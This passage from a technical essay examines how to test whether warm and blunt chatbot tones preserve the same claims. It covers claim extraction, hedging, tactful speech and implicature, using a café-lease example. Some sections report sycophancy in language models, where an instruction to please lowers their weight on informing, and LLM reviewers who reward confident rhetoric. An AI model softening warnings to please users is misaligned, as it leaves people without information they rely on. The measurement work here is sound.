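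The remedy is to extract recommendations and evaluations as claims of their own type. Some existing systems do part of this. Factcheck-GPT, another fact-checking system that Metropolitansky and Larson tested, sorts sentences into factual claims, opinions, non-claims such as questions and commands, and everything else. A tester could keep the opinions and commands that a fact-checker would discard. In argument mining, which extracts claims and reasons from debates, some labelling schemes separate value judgments and proposals from facts, but they are meant for analysing an argument and don't compare two versions of an answer.

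For the café answers, a list with types might look like this:

| Type | B | W2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Savings are $7,500; costs are $4,000 a month; income is $2,500 a month | Costs are $4,000 a month; income is $2,500 a month |
| Forecast | The savings will be gone by the end of month five | Money could get a little tight around month five |
| Recommendation | Do not sign the lease | Perhaps take another look at the lease |
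| Evaluation | None | The café is a lovely idea |

W2 supports two of B's three facts, but not B's forecast or recommendation. An overall score of two out of five would hide this pattern. Comparing the two recommendations side by side also helps a checker notice that they concern the same lease but propose different actions. Checkers need a separate rule for deciding whether a weaker version of a claim counts as the same claim.

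The tester should prompt such an extractor to turn commands into statements and to keep every condition and hedge. A separate row for evaluations lets her decide how to treat phrases like "a lovely idea" without running the extraction again. She should also measure coverage for each type of claim, because an extractor that finds facts well may still miss advice. For instance, she could mark every recommendation in 50 answers by hand and count how many the extractor found.

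### Keeping the details of a claim

Claims that are too small lose their context, and a claim that is too large becomes wrong if a single detail is wrong. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) addresses this by attaching qualifiers to a basic triplet. From "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments", it extracts "France / has population of / 64.5 million" and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers.

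The checker reads the whole claim, so it has the context, and then marks the part that is wrong. The score counts each triplet and each qualifier as one unit and ignores repetitions:

TriQuaScore = supported units / all units

From B-wrong, TriQua could extract "savings / will be / gone" with the qualifier "by the end of month nine". The checker would flag only the qualifier, so the tester could see that the two answers disagree about the date.

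Partial credit is less appropriate here. B-wrong makes four claims apart from the advice, and one is wrong, so an ordinary count gives 3/4, or 0.75. Counting qualifiers separately, such as "a month" for the costs and again for the income, gives seven units and raises the score to 6/7, or 0.86. Knowing that her savings will run out doesn't help the café owner if she has the wrong month. TriQua's structure is useful for finding errors, but a tester should still count the whole claim as failed.

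On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQuaScore's correlation with human factuality scores was 0.89 to 0.91, depending on the model used. Its average error was smaller than that of VeriScore or RefChecker with all five models. Counting units instead of whole claims reduced the error, for example from 0.092 to 0.082 with the main model. But the human scores were also calculated from very small facts, which favours a score that divides claims finely. TriQua extracts only factual information, so it misses advice, as the systems above do.

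Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in RefChecker, the tool inside FiSCo. On long answers about subjects such as psychology and virology, the source didn't support 7% and 9% of RefChecker's plain triplets by two judge models' ratings, compared with about 1.5% and 2% for TriQua. Abstract claims often don't fit into subject, relation and object, and an answer about someone's business plan may contain several such claims.

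Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, check whether a rewritten claim still states what the original did. Their atoms have four parts, a subject, a relation, an object and a set of modifiers that affect whether the claim is true. The modifiers include negation, quantity, time, place, comparison and words such as "only". The check works as follows:

1. A language model trained for the task extracts the atoms of the original claim.
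2. A program turns each atom back into a sentence.
3. An NLI model decides whether the rewrite entails that sentence.
4. Separate rules compare dates, months, quantities and words such as "only".
5. The rewrite passes only if every atom passes both checks.

This all-or-nothing rule suits the café answers. W1 would pass because it contains everything in B, while W2 and B-wrong would fail however many of their other claims match. The check doesn't detect added claims, so a tester would have to run it in both directions. Cen and colleagues used false claims as originals and failed rewrites that corrected them. A test of content invariance needs to be just as strict, because an answer that is right in one tone and wrong in the other has changed its content.

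Two experts labelled 400 pairs, with a kappa of 0.84 between them, and the check agreed with their final labels on 87.5% of the pairs. It was better at passing faithful rewrites than at rejecting unfaithful ones. Based on the published precision and recall, it passed 170 of the 180 rewrites that the experts accepted, but also about 40 of the 220 that they rejected.

When the researchers removed structured extraction and judged the texts directly, precision fell from 81% to 60%. The trained extractor produced correct atoms for 94% of test claims, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1 with a prompt. The extractor was trained on 2,000 hand-labelled examples of the same kind as the test claims, so a tester can't expect 94% on warm advice without labelling her own examples.

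Modality, the difference between "will" and "might", has fewer safeguards than dates or quantities. It isn't on the list of modifiers, and no separate rule compares it. It appears only in a diagnosis called ScopeLoss, which labels rewrites that have deleted or weakened part of a claim. The diagnosis applies after a rewrite has failed, so only the NLI model can detect that "might be gone" doesn't entail "will be gone". Even among failed rewrites, ScopeLoss identified only 72% of the cases the experts marked.

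### Different splits and accumulated errors

DnD extracted nearly four times as many claims as VeriScore from the same answers, and any score based on a share of claims depends on such counts. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural stopping point. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but one could also extract "California exists".

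The strict FiSCo score for B and W2 depends on how the extractor divides the same two answers into claims. With the social remarks left out, the score is 0.67. It falls to 0.57 if the extractor merges costs and income into one claim, and rises to 0.82 if it divides each of them into three ("the café has costs", "the costs are monthly", "the costs are $4,000").

Metropolitansky and Larson compared extractors using a single list of elements for each sentence, and a tester can compare warm and blunt answers in a similar way. She merges the claims from both answers into one list, removes duplicates, and checks each answer against every item. A point that both answers make then counts the same number of times for each, however finely the extractor split it. The list should keep stronger and weaker versions of a claim as separate items, because merging "will be gone" with "could get a little tight"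 would erase the difference.

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, offers three automatic checks for a list of claims. Completeness is the probability that the claims, joined together, support the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the original supports. The third check, semantic entropy, measures how much the claims repeat each other. A model groups overlapping claims into clusters, and the score is

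−Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of claims in cluster C. Six different claims score 1.79, using natural logarithms. If two of the six both give the café's monthly costs in different words, the score falls to 1.56.

The completeness check is the most useful for tone settings because it isn't limited to verifiable content. If the extractor drops "Do not sign the lease", the remaining claims no longer support the whole of B, and the extraction should fail the check. However, a tester may need to run the check with a general model, because Huang trained a specialized one on Wikipedia summaries, which contain little or no advice. That model reached 99% accuracy on similar synthetic data but only 72% on MNLI, the general collection of sentence pairs, where the best ordinary NLI model in the comparison reached 94%.

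Errors in extraction and matching also compound. Suppose the extractor finds 88% of the claims, as Claimify did with verifiable elements, and the checker recognises 82% of the changed ones, roughly AtomEval's rate. If the two kinds of error are independent, the tester will detect about 72% of the claims that the warm answer has changed. An extractor built for fact-checking may find almost none of the claims in advice, and even a perfect checker can't compare claims that were never extracted.

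The scores also depend on which model is used as the checker. Xu and colleagues rescored 400 pairs of answers with three other checkers. The Spearman correlations with the original scores were between 0.50 and 0.57, so two checkers can rank the same answers quite differently. A developer choosing between two warm settings could therefore get a different winner from each checker, although Xu and colleagues consider the results consistent.

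Checking each claim against the full text of the other answer, as FiSCo does, reduces the errors that a bad extraction causes. If a tester instead compares two extracted lists, a claim that the extractor missed in the warm answer will seem to be missing from the answer itself. Shortening a claim can also produce a false match. For example, "Don't sign the lease if the rent stays this high" may be shortened to "The café owner should not sign the lease", which matches B's advice exactly, although the original allows signing at a lower rent.

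It may be better not to split short texts. Liu and colleagues compared direct checking with three ways of splitting, including TriQua, on a set of short, difficult claims that came with evidence. With the larger of the two models they highlight, direct checking had an F1 of 86.2% and TriQua 85.9%. With the smaller one, the scores were 87.6% and 83.5%. They attribute such losses partly to errors that begin in extraction, and partly to TriQua rejecting a whole claim if any part of it was rejected.

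B is short enough to check directly. In an answer with 20 claims, a single verdict wouldn't show which claim changed, so listing the claims is worth the extra errors. The tester can reduce those errors by reading the original sentences behind every claim marked as missing or contradicted. She also needs to read some answers in full to find claims the extractor didn't list.

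## Hedges and the strength of a claim

A tester who has listed the claims in two answers still needs a rule for claims that one answer states more weakly, such as "could get a little tight" in place of "will be gone". Hedges make this hard because people use them both to express doubt and to be polite.

Fu and colleagues' weights showed that hedges make a message slightly more polite, whereas insisting on a fact makes it less polite. For *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013), crowdworkers rated the politeness of 4,353 requests between Wikipedia editors, on a scale where the average request scores 0. Requests that insisted on a fact, as in "in fact you did link", averaged −0.38. Training a model to sound polite could therefore make it hedge more and state facts less firmly.

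But people can be polite in many ways besides hedging. Requests with a greeting averaged 0.43, so a model can probably sound warm without weakening its claims, as W1 does.

### What a hedge weakens

Hedges can weaken a claim's certainty, its degree, its source or the obligation it places on the reader. W2, the weakened warm answer, has no source hedge, so the table adds one.

| What the hedge weakens | Wording | Firmer wording | What the hedge leaves open |
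|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "money could get a little tight" | "money will get a little tight" | Money may never get tight |
| Degree | "a little tight" | "very tight" | She may get by with small economies |
| Source | "I think money could get a little tight" | "money could get a little tight" | The adviser may be wrong about the risk |
| Obligation | "you might want to take another look at the lease" | "you must take another look at the lease" | She may sign without looking again |

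A list of hedge words can't do this sorting, because "might" weakens an obligation in W2 but weakens certainty in "money might run out". It also misses understatement by negation, such as "not terrible".

Deleting the hedges from W2 leaves "money will get tight in month five, so take another look at the lease". This is still weaker than B, the blunt answer, because it doesn't say that the savings will be gone or that she shouldn't sign. "Tight" and "take another look" are weak even without a hedge. A tester who only counts hedges will therefore underestimate how much W2 has lost.

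Some hedges are also justified. The café's costs and income are estimates, so "could" may be more accurate than B's "will". But B and W2 would still differ in content. If the uncertainty is real, both answers should express it, whichever tone the user chooses.

### Two conventions for scoring

Under a strict convention, a claim weakened by a hedge counts as a different claim, while under a lenient one, the hedge is part of the tone and the claim counts as preserved if both answers make the same basic point.

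Under the strict convention, W2 supports two of B's five claims: the costs and the income. A lenient scorer could also count the forecast and the advice, since both answers predict money trouble around month five and urge caution about the lease. That makes four out of five, with only the $7,500 missing. If W2 also mentioned the $7,500, the lenient scorer would give it five out of five and the strict scorer would give it three.

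Cen and colleagues' AtomEval treats a change from "will" to "might" as lost content, but two recent studies of rewriting mostly treat such changes as style.

### Hedges in scientific claims

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rewording a scientific claim changes a model's verdict on it. Under its annotation guidelines, replacing "consistently outperforms" with "arguably outperforms" preserves the stated fact. Replacing "20% better" with "approximately 20% better" does not, because it widens the range of values that would make the claim true.

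The guidelines' test for doubtful cases is whether any possible evidence would support one version and not the other. By that test, the "arguably" example looks wrong. A method that beats its rival on eight out of ten datasets arguably outperforms it, but doesn't consistently outperform it. Even people who set out to separate hedging from content can find their own rule hard to apply.

The experiment used claims from scientific papers. Each claim came with a table or figure that supported it and an altered version that refuted it. A language model rewrote the claims under several instructions, one of which asked for a more cautious tone. Every instruction told the model not to change the factual content. Eleven other models then judged each claim ten times against each piece of evidence, and the share of "support" verdicts served as the probability of support.

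Cautious rewrites raised this probability in all 11 models. The average rise was between 0.018 and 0.062 when the evidence supported the claim, and between 0.024 and 0.090 when it refuted the claim. Inserting a single cautious word, such as "approximately", raised the probability by 0.014 to 0.037 when the evidence refuted the claim. Correcting the grammar had little effect.

A weaker claim is easier to support, so if the hedges had changed the content, we would expect a rise with both kinds of evidence. The rise might also occur because models trust cautious writing more. Wu and colleagues tried to rule out changes of meaning by removing the rewrites with a hedge just before a number or a comparison, which were about a quarter of the cautious ones. For the one model they checked, the rise was almost as large without them. But this filter misses hedges elsewhere in the sentence, such as "suggested"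 in place of "indicated".

The rewrites seldom changed a model's final verdict, because most of the probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. A tester who records only "supported" or "not supported" could therefore miss a consistent weakening that would be visible in the probabilities.

Four members of the research team also judged whether a sample of the rewrites had kept the original meaning, and said yes in 81.8% of 391 judgments. Their agreement was low by Fleiss' kappa (0.25) but higher by Gwet's AC1 (0.71), which is less affected when one label is much more common than the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that the annotators agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon, but not on which rewrites had them.

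One annotator found a change of meaning in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. They judged partly different claims, but a sevenfold difference is still a reason not to rely on a single annotator. The sample of cautious rewrites also excluded those with a hedge before a number or comparison, so changes of meaning are probably more common in the full set than in the sample.

### Confidence in papers under review

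Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, treat the confidence an author expresses as separate from the substance of the research. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, once to sound more confident and once to sound less so. They told the model it could use more or fewer hedges and boosters (words such as "clearly" that express certainty) but must not alter "the substantive strength or scope of the scientific claims".

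They checked the content with sentence embeddings, with a measure of shared vocabulary, and with AlignScore, a trained model that scores whether two texts are factually consistent:

| Version | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words | Embedding similarity to original | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.9 | – | – |
| High confidence | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Low confidence | 13.6 | 0.7 | 0.998 | 0.895 |

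The low-confidence papers have nine times as many hedges as the originals, yet their embedding similarity is almost perfect and their shared-vocabulary score is 0.993. These checks show that the rewrites kept the topic and technical terms, but they can't show that the claims are as strong as before.

AlignScore is more informative because it responds to hedges. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues removed hedges and boosters, the low-confidence score rose from 0.895 to 0.935, closing more than half of the gap with the high-confidence version. They take the remaining high scores as evidence that the content survived. Under the strict convention, the lower score before removal suggests that some claims became weaker. They also averaged AlignScore over both directions, which can hide a loss in only one of them.

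They rewrote passages of their own paper in the same way, and "we therefore evaluate" became "we therefore attempt to assess" in the low-confidence version. An attempt can fail, so the new sentence doesn't entail the old one.

Six language models reviewed both versions, and all six gave the confident version the higher score between 1.3 and 7.0 times as often as the hesitant one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, 21.0% of the papers passed the acceptance threshold only in the confident version, and 2.8% only in the hesitant version. All six models also tended to rate the confident version higher for soundness, significance and evidence.

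Hedges seem to matter more than boosters here. Adding hedges to the confident papers lowered the scores from all three models tested, but adding boosters to the hesitant papers also lowered the scores rather than raising them.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that the models reward confident rhetoric regardless of scientific content. This is a reasonable criticism of a reviewer, who has the results and should judge those instead of the author's manner. It is less convincing for advice, because the café owner has no results to consult and relies mainly on the answer's wording to tell how serious the adviser thinks the problem is.

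Hedging made claims look better supported in one study and papers look weaker in the other. The effect of hedges on an LLM judge comparing warm and blunt versions of an answer may also depend on the task, even if the judge is prompted to treat hedges as style.

### Choosing a convention

The lenient convention avoids false alarms about hedges that hardly matter. One of Wu and colleagues' cautious rewrites changes "46.6% of participants" to "approximately 46.6%", which is very unlikely to change what anyone does. "I think" may matter equally little in a chatbot's answer, since the user already knows who is giving the advice. A strict test would fail many harmless warm answers because of such phrases, and a developer might start to ignore it.

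But the lenient convention allows the change that a warm setting is likely to make, and it puts no obvious limit on how far that change can go. "Will be gone" can become "will probably be gone", then "could be gone", then "could get a little tight". Each step looks like a small change of tone, but the last version no longer warns her that she will run out of money.

The strict convention has a clearer rule, under which two versions make different claims if one could be true and the other false. It also doesn't require the tester to guess whether the model was being tactful. But it treats "approximately 46.6%" and "could get a little tight" as the same kind of failure, although the first is trivial and the second could cost the café owner her savings.

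A sensible compromise is to use the strict convention for the main result and report the lenient one beside it. The difference between them shows how much of the loss comes from softening. W2 loses three of B's claims under the strict convention and one under the lenient, so two of the losses are softened claims and the third is an omission. Reporting both also makes it easier to compare results from testers who disagree about how much softening counts as a loss.

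### How readers interpret tact

The best argument for leniency is that readers may recognize when a hedge is merely polite. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), tested this with 810 adults in France. Participants imagined their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon and, separately, from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, but all of these participants considered deafness the worse news.

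For each condition, participants rated how well every probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. The highest-rated probability was treated as their interpretation of "possibly". They then said whether the doctor had used the word because he was unsure or to be tactful.

| Condition | Participants who saw tact | Average probability if read as doubt | Average probability if read as tact |
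|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 17.4% | 57% | 71% |
| Deafness | 60.0% | 55% | 74% |

Participants were more likely to take the doctor's word as tact when the news was worse, and those who did thought the doctor had a higher probability in mind. The 295 who took it as doubt in both cases gave nearly equal estimates on average, 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness. Bonnefon and Villejoubert therefore attribute the higher overall estimate for deafness to politeness. But participants chose their own interpretation, so those who already expected bad news may have been more inclined to see tact.

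Later work supports the general idea. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* (Sirota and Juanchich, 2015) cites several studies in which hearers who thought a speaker was being polite or cautious took the risk to be higher than stated, even when the speaker had given a number. The paper's own experiment looked at speakers, asking 132 Americans to choose one of seven phrases to tell a friend about a 50% risk that his car would break down or his stocks would lose value.

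Participants who said they had tried to be tactful chose a phrase for a lower risk 51% of the time in the car scenario, compared with 14% of those who had only tried to convey the probability. In the stocks scenario, the figures were 26% and 6%. So tactful speakers understate risks, and hearers are partly right to correct for it.

The two effects needn't cancel out. Sirota and Juanchich note that speakers mostly said they were trying to inform, while hearers in earlier research mostly thought speakers were protecting themselves from blame. A hearer can therefore correct for tact that wasn't there. In the French study, 40% of participants thought "possibly" expressed real doubt even when the condition was deafness, and those who read it as tact still put the probability at only 74% on average.

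If W2's readers split in the same way, some will recover part of the warning and others will take "could" literally. But these studies are about doctors and friends, and people may not expect a chatbot to soften bad news. Users who have chosen a warm setting might expect it more than other users.

### Measuring strength on a scale

Instead of deciding whether each hedge counts, a tester can measure how much it changes what readers understand. She shows each version to a different group of people and asks the same questions about it, for example:

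- How likely does the adviser think it is that the café owner will run out of money by the end of month five, from 0 to 100?
- How serious does the adviser think the money problem is, from 0 to 10?
- How strongly does the adviser recommend against signing the lease, from 0 to 10?

The questions ask what the adviser thinks, as in the French study, because readers who know the café's figures can work out the answer for themselves. Separate groups read each version so that people don't notice the difference between versions and exaggerate it.

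Suppose 20 people read B, 20 read W1 and 20 read W2, with these invented average ratings:

| Question | B | W1 | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of running out of money (0–100) | 96 | 94 | 51 |
| Seriousness of the problem (0–10) | 9.4 | 9.1 | 3.8 |
| Strength of the advice not to sign (0–10) | 9.7 | 9.4 | 3.2 |

W1 is close to B on every question, so its kind remarks barely change the message. W2 is much weaker in all three respects, and the separate rows show that the problem isn't limited to "could".

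The gap in probability between B and W2 is 96 − 51, or 45 points. To see how precise this is, the tester computes the standard error from the standard deviations s and the numbers of readers n:

SE = √(s_B² / n_B + s_W2² / n_W2)

If the standard deviation is 5 for B and 22 for W2, the standard error of the gap is √(25/20 + 484/20), or about 5. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35 to 55 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

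The large standard deviation for W2 might reflect two readings of "could". Twelve readers might take it as doubt and average 35, while eight take it as tact and average 75. The overall average of 51 would then describe neither group. Even the readers who recognise the tact would average 21 points below B. Asking readers afterwards whether the adviser was unsure or tactful would help explain such a split.

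The tester can also change one hedge at a time to find out which matters most. If replacing "could" with "will" raises the probability rating but leaves the seriousness rating unchanged, "a little tight" is probably lowering the seriousness rating.

Even with a scale, the tester has to decide in advance how large a gap she will accept, and a 10-point gap may matter more for a medical warning than for a restaurant tip. People also attach different numbers to the same words. In Sirota and Juanchich's experiment, one participant put "rather probable" at 60% and another at 80%. Assigning readers to versions at random keeps these differences from favouring one tone on average, but small groups may still differ by chance.

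The tester can use a language model to answer the same questions about thousands of answers at little cost. However, a single number from the model may not reflect how much 20 people would disagree, and repeating the question only measures the model's consistency. The tester should compare the model's numbers with people's ratings on a sample that includes softened warnings. If the model rates W2 at 85 because it attributes the soft wording to the adviser's tact, its ratings won't reflect the weakening that many human readers would notice.

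## Implied meaning that the metrics miss

An implicature is harder for a checker to find than a hedge because it may have no word of its own. The reader infers it from what the speaker chose to say and what she left out.

Someone who says "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo didn't eat all of it. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) explain in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* that this is because a speaker who knew that Jo had finished the cake would normally say so. But the speaker can add "in fact, Jo ate all of it" without contradiction. Speakers can deny an implicature like this one in a way that they can't deny what they state outright.

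Suppose an employee asks a chatbot what it thinks of his report, and the report's conclusion doesn't follow from its data. Here are three gentle answers:

- "The font is very easy to read." He asked about the report, and an answer with something better to praise would probably have praised it. Many readers would conclude that the report is bad.
- "It wasn't terrible." Taken literally, this rules out only the worst verdict, so the report could be excellent. Most people would understand that it was mediocre at best.
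- Four compliments, and then "the conclusion doesn't follow from the data". This states the flaw in full, but its position makes it look like a detail.

### When claims and conclusions come apart

The compliments show how two texts can state the same claims and leave readers with different conclusions. Compare these versions:

- "The conclusion doesn't follow from the data. The font is easy to read, the charts are neat, the summary is short and the title is good."
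- "The font is easy to read, the charts are neat, the summary is short and the title is good. The conclusion doesn't follow from the data."

The two versions entail each other, and all five claims match in both directions, so FiSCo's strict score is 1.00. But a reader who sees the flaw first may rewrite the report, while one who sees it last may fix a sentence and send it.

The metrics can also miss a shared meaning that one version only implies. "The report is poor" and "the font is very easy to read" have no claim in common, so an NLI model should label the pair neutral in both directions, which gives a strict score of 0. But an employee who takes the hint in the remark about the font will also conclude that the report is poor.

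Content invariance is defined to cover only stated claims, so the reordered pair passes and the font pair fails. Failing the font pair seems right for a tone setting, because an employee who misses the hint and takes the compliment at face value gets no warning. The reordered pair is more worrying because it passes every automatic check, so the tester has no reason to look at it again.

### A model of polite speech

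Psychologists use Rational Speech Act models to describe mathematically how listeners understand hints. In these models, a listener considers why the speaker chose these words over the alternatives. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) gives an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may use only one word to pick out an object, and she says "blue". She could mean either blue object, but "circle" would have identified the circle for certain, so the listener in the model gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. The remark about the font works in much the same way, since a speaker who liked the report's argument could have praised that.

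This speaker wants only to inform. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, add the wish to be kind. In the simpler version of their model, the value to the speaker of saying w when the true state is s is

U(w; s) = φ × ln P(s | w) + (1 − φ) × E[V | w] − C(w)

P(s | w) is the probability that a literal listener who hears w assigns to the true state s, so the first term rewards information. E[V | w] is how good that listener would expect the state to be, so the second term rewards good news, whether or not it is true. C(w) is a small penalty for longer phrases. The weight φ runs from 0 (only kindness matters) to 1 (only information matters). The speaker chooses each phrase with a probability proportional to e^(αU), so a larger α means she picks the best phrase more consistently.

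A more sophisticated listener knows that speakers choose their words like this and works backwards:

P(s, φ | w) ∝ P(w | s, φ) × P(s) × P(φ)

He estimates two things at once, how good the work was and how kind the speaker was trying to be.

Suppose an adviser thinks the café owner's business plan deserves 0, 1 or 2 points and has three phrases to choose from. These invented numbers show how a literal listener would understand each one:

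| Phrase | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| "It was good" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.75 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we set α to 1, ignore the penalty for longer phrases and treat the three ratings as equally likely beforehand. If the adviser cares only about informing (φ = 1), her probability of choosing a phrase is proportional to its number in the table. For a plan worth 0 points, she says "it wasn't terrible" with probability 0.10 / (0.80 + 0.10 + 0.05), or about 0.11.

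A kind adviser might give both goals equal weight (φ = 0.5). Each phrase's score is then the square root of its number in the table, multiplied by e raised to half its average. For the same plan, the scores are 1.01 for "terrible", 0.62 for "wasn't terrible" and 0.54 for "good". She says "it wasn't terrible" with probability 0.29, which is 0.62 divided by the total of 2.17.

The same calculation for the other ratings gives the middle columns below. Scaling each of them to add up to 1 gives the listener's conclusions:

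| Points the plan deserves | Informing adviser says "wasn't terrible" | Kind adviser says it | Listener's conclusion, informing adviser | Listener's conclusion, kind adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 57% | 43% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 33% | 31% |

A listener infers a worse plan from "It wasn't terrible" when they know that the adviser is kind. The probability of the lowest rating rises from 10% to 25%, and the expected rating falls from 1.23 points to 1.06.

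A listener who doesn't know whether his adviser is the kind one can learn something from her words. If he starts at even odds, the probability that she is the kind one falls to 39% after "it was terrible" and rises to 57% after "it was good". After "it wasn't terrible" it is 52%, so he learns almost nothing about her motives. Yoon and colleagues make the same point about "not bad", which could be an honest description of decent work or a kind description of bad work.

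Someone who has chosen a warm setting knows that its answers tend to be kind, so she may discount "the plan has some promise", while a user of the blunt setting may take it literally. Identical answers could therefore convey different things under the two settings, and comparing the texts would not reveal the difference.

Some evidence suggests that people discount kind words. In *Talking with tact* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2016), 35 participants read short stories in which Bob comments on Ann's cake or a similar effort. The stories said whether Bob wanted to be honest, nice or mean, and participants estimated his real opinion on a scale of five hearts. They inferred a lower opinion from his positive words when he wanted to be nice than when he wanted to be honest. For negative words, his goal made no such difference, presumably because a nice person has little reason to call a good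 cake bad. The experiment didn't include negated phrases, so the result for "it wasn't terrible" is a prediction of the model, not a measurement.

The full 2020 model adds a third goal, making a particular impression on the listener. In that model, φ is the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project, and three separate weights describe how much she values informing, being kind and projecting that image. A speaker who wants to seem both honest and kind prefers indirect phrases such as "it wasn't terrible". In the experiment for *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, 202 people chose among eight phrases. Those who aimed to be both informative and kind used more negation to describe bad work than those with only one of these goals.

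### Language models in the same task

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave models the same kind of stories and phrases and fitted the full model to their choices. A tester could do this under a warm and a blunt setting to see whether the balance shifts. These are some of the inferred values of φ:

| Speakers | φ |
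|---|---|
| People told to be informative | 0.49 |
| People told to be kind | 0.37 |
| People told to be both | 0.36 |
| Small Qwen and Llama models after one kind of preference training (PPO) | about 0.7 |
| Small Qwen model after another kind (DPO) | almost 1 |

The small models therefore project more informativeness than people do. The comparison is rough because the people were given a goal and rated work in hearts, while the models used a five-star scale. Murthy and colleagues found that commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also favoured information when given no goal. Reasoning before answering raised φ in these models by 0.23 with a small reasoning budget and 0.21 with a medium one.

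The instruction closest to a warm tone setting told a model to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback. It sharply lowered φ in all three companies' models, reduced the weight on informing and raised the weight on making an impression. People given the same goal showed much smaller changes in these values. Murthy and colleagues consider this combination a signature of sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of the truth. But the instruction explicitly played down information, so a setting that asks only for warmth may have a weaker effect.

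The fitted weights describe a tendency, so they can't show what a particular answer implies. They also fit the choices only moderately well, with a mean squared error of 0.03 on held-out data, against 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. The method needs a fixed list of phrases. When Murthy and colleagues tried to extend it to free text, smaller models couldn't produce a set of alternatives that covered the whole range from bad to good.

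Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, studied both kinds of task. GPT-4o's choices among the eight fixed phrases had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with people's choices, while the correlations for two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were below 0.2. When asked to be both informative and kind about very poor work, people and the best-fitting open model preferred "it wasn't terrible" to "it was bad". When asked only to inform, people often switched to "it was bad", but models sometimes kept the softer phrase.

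With no stated goal, GPT-4o made almost the same choices as when it was told to be informative (a correlation of 0.99). Llama 3.3 70B's choices with no stated goal most closely matched those it made when told to be both informative and kind (0.80). A model's default tone isn't necessarily neutral, so testers shouldn't use it as the baseline for warm and blunt answers.

Zhao and Hawkins then had 156 people and three models write their own feedback. Of the 1,248 responses, only 527 (42%) followed the pattern of a single adjective such as "good" or "terrible", and just 35 of those used negation to be polite. A test built only on "it wasn't terrible" would therefore miss most of the ways real feedback implies things. For example, models often responded to poor work by combining a compliment with a suggestion.

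People and models differed most in their feedback on good work. As ratings rose, both gave more compliments, but people hedged less while the models kept more of their hedges and indirect phrasing. Zhao and Hawkins suggest, but didn't test, that people may take hedged praise as more negative than it is, since a person who liked the work would have praised it plainly.

Zhao and Hawkins asked people which responses they preferred, and the models' responses won 66% of the comparisons with human ones. The raters knew how good the work was supposed to be, so they didn't have to infer this from the feedback. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that some raters picked whichever response sounded nicer. A developer who chooses a warm setting based on user preference could have the same problem.

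### Implied meaning in NLI models

Since NLI labels depend on what an ordinary reader would infer, NLI models could in principle handle both stated claims and implicature. Jeretič and colleagues tested this in 2020 with IMPPRES, more than 25,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In logic, "Jo ate some of the cake" is neutral towards "Jo didn't eat all of the cake", because the first can be true whether or not the second is. A model that captures the implicature should label the pair entailment.

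BERT, trained on the general NLI collection MNLI, reliably inferred "not all" from "some". It did worse on other word pairs and treated several of them as synonyms, most notably "or" and "and". Jeretič and colleagues had three experts examine 200 sentence pairs from MNLI. At least two of the experts agreed on an implicature in only three pairs, so the training data contained very few clear examples.

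Templates also cover only implicatures that depend on particular words, and no word in "the font is very easy to read" signals that the report is bad. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, study this looser kind of inference with a dataset called INLI. They divide entailments into explicit ones, which follow from the wording, and implied ones, which also depend on something further, such as social knowledge or an understanding of figurative language. In one example, Diane asks Sophie whether she would like to go to a party, and Sophie answers "I am too tired." The explicit entailment is that Sophie claims to be too tired, and the implied one is that she would prefer not to go.

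INLI has 10,000 premises, each with an implied entailment, an explicit entailment, a neutral statement and a contradiction. Havaldar and colleagues started from four datasets in which people had already recorded the implied meaning. Two contain indirect answers to questions, and two contain social norms. Google's Gemini-Pro turned each record into a premise and an implied entailment, then wrote the other three statements. The six researchers labelled a sample of 200 pairs, with three labels per pair, and the majority label matched the dataset's 93.5% of the time.

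They then trained the same model, T5-XXL, on each of four standard NLI collections and tested it on INLI. A separate classifier estimated how many of the entailments in each collection were implied:

| Training data | Share of its entailments that are implied | Accuracy on implied entailments | Accuracy on explicit entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9% | 50.0% | 94.3% |
| MNLI | 4% | 52.8% | 96.5% |
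| WANLI | 5% | 52.5% | 90.5% |
| ANLI | 16% | 71.4% | 98.3% |

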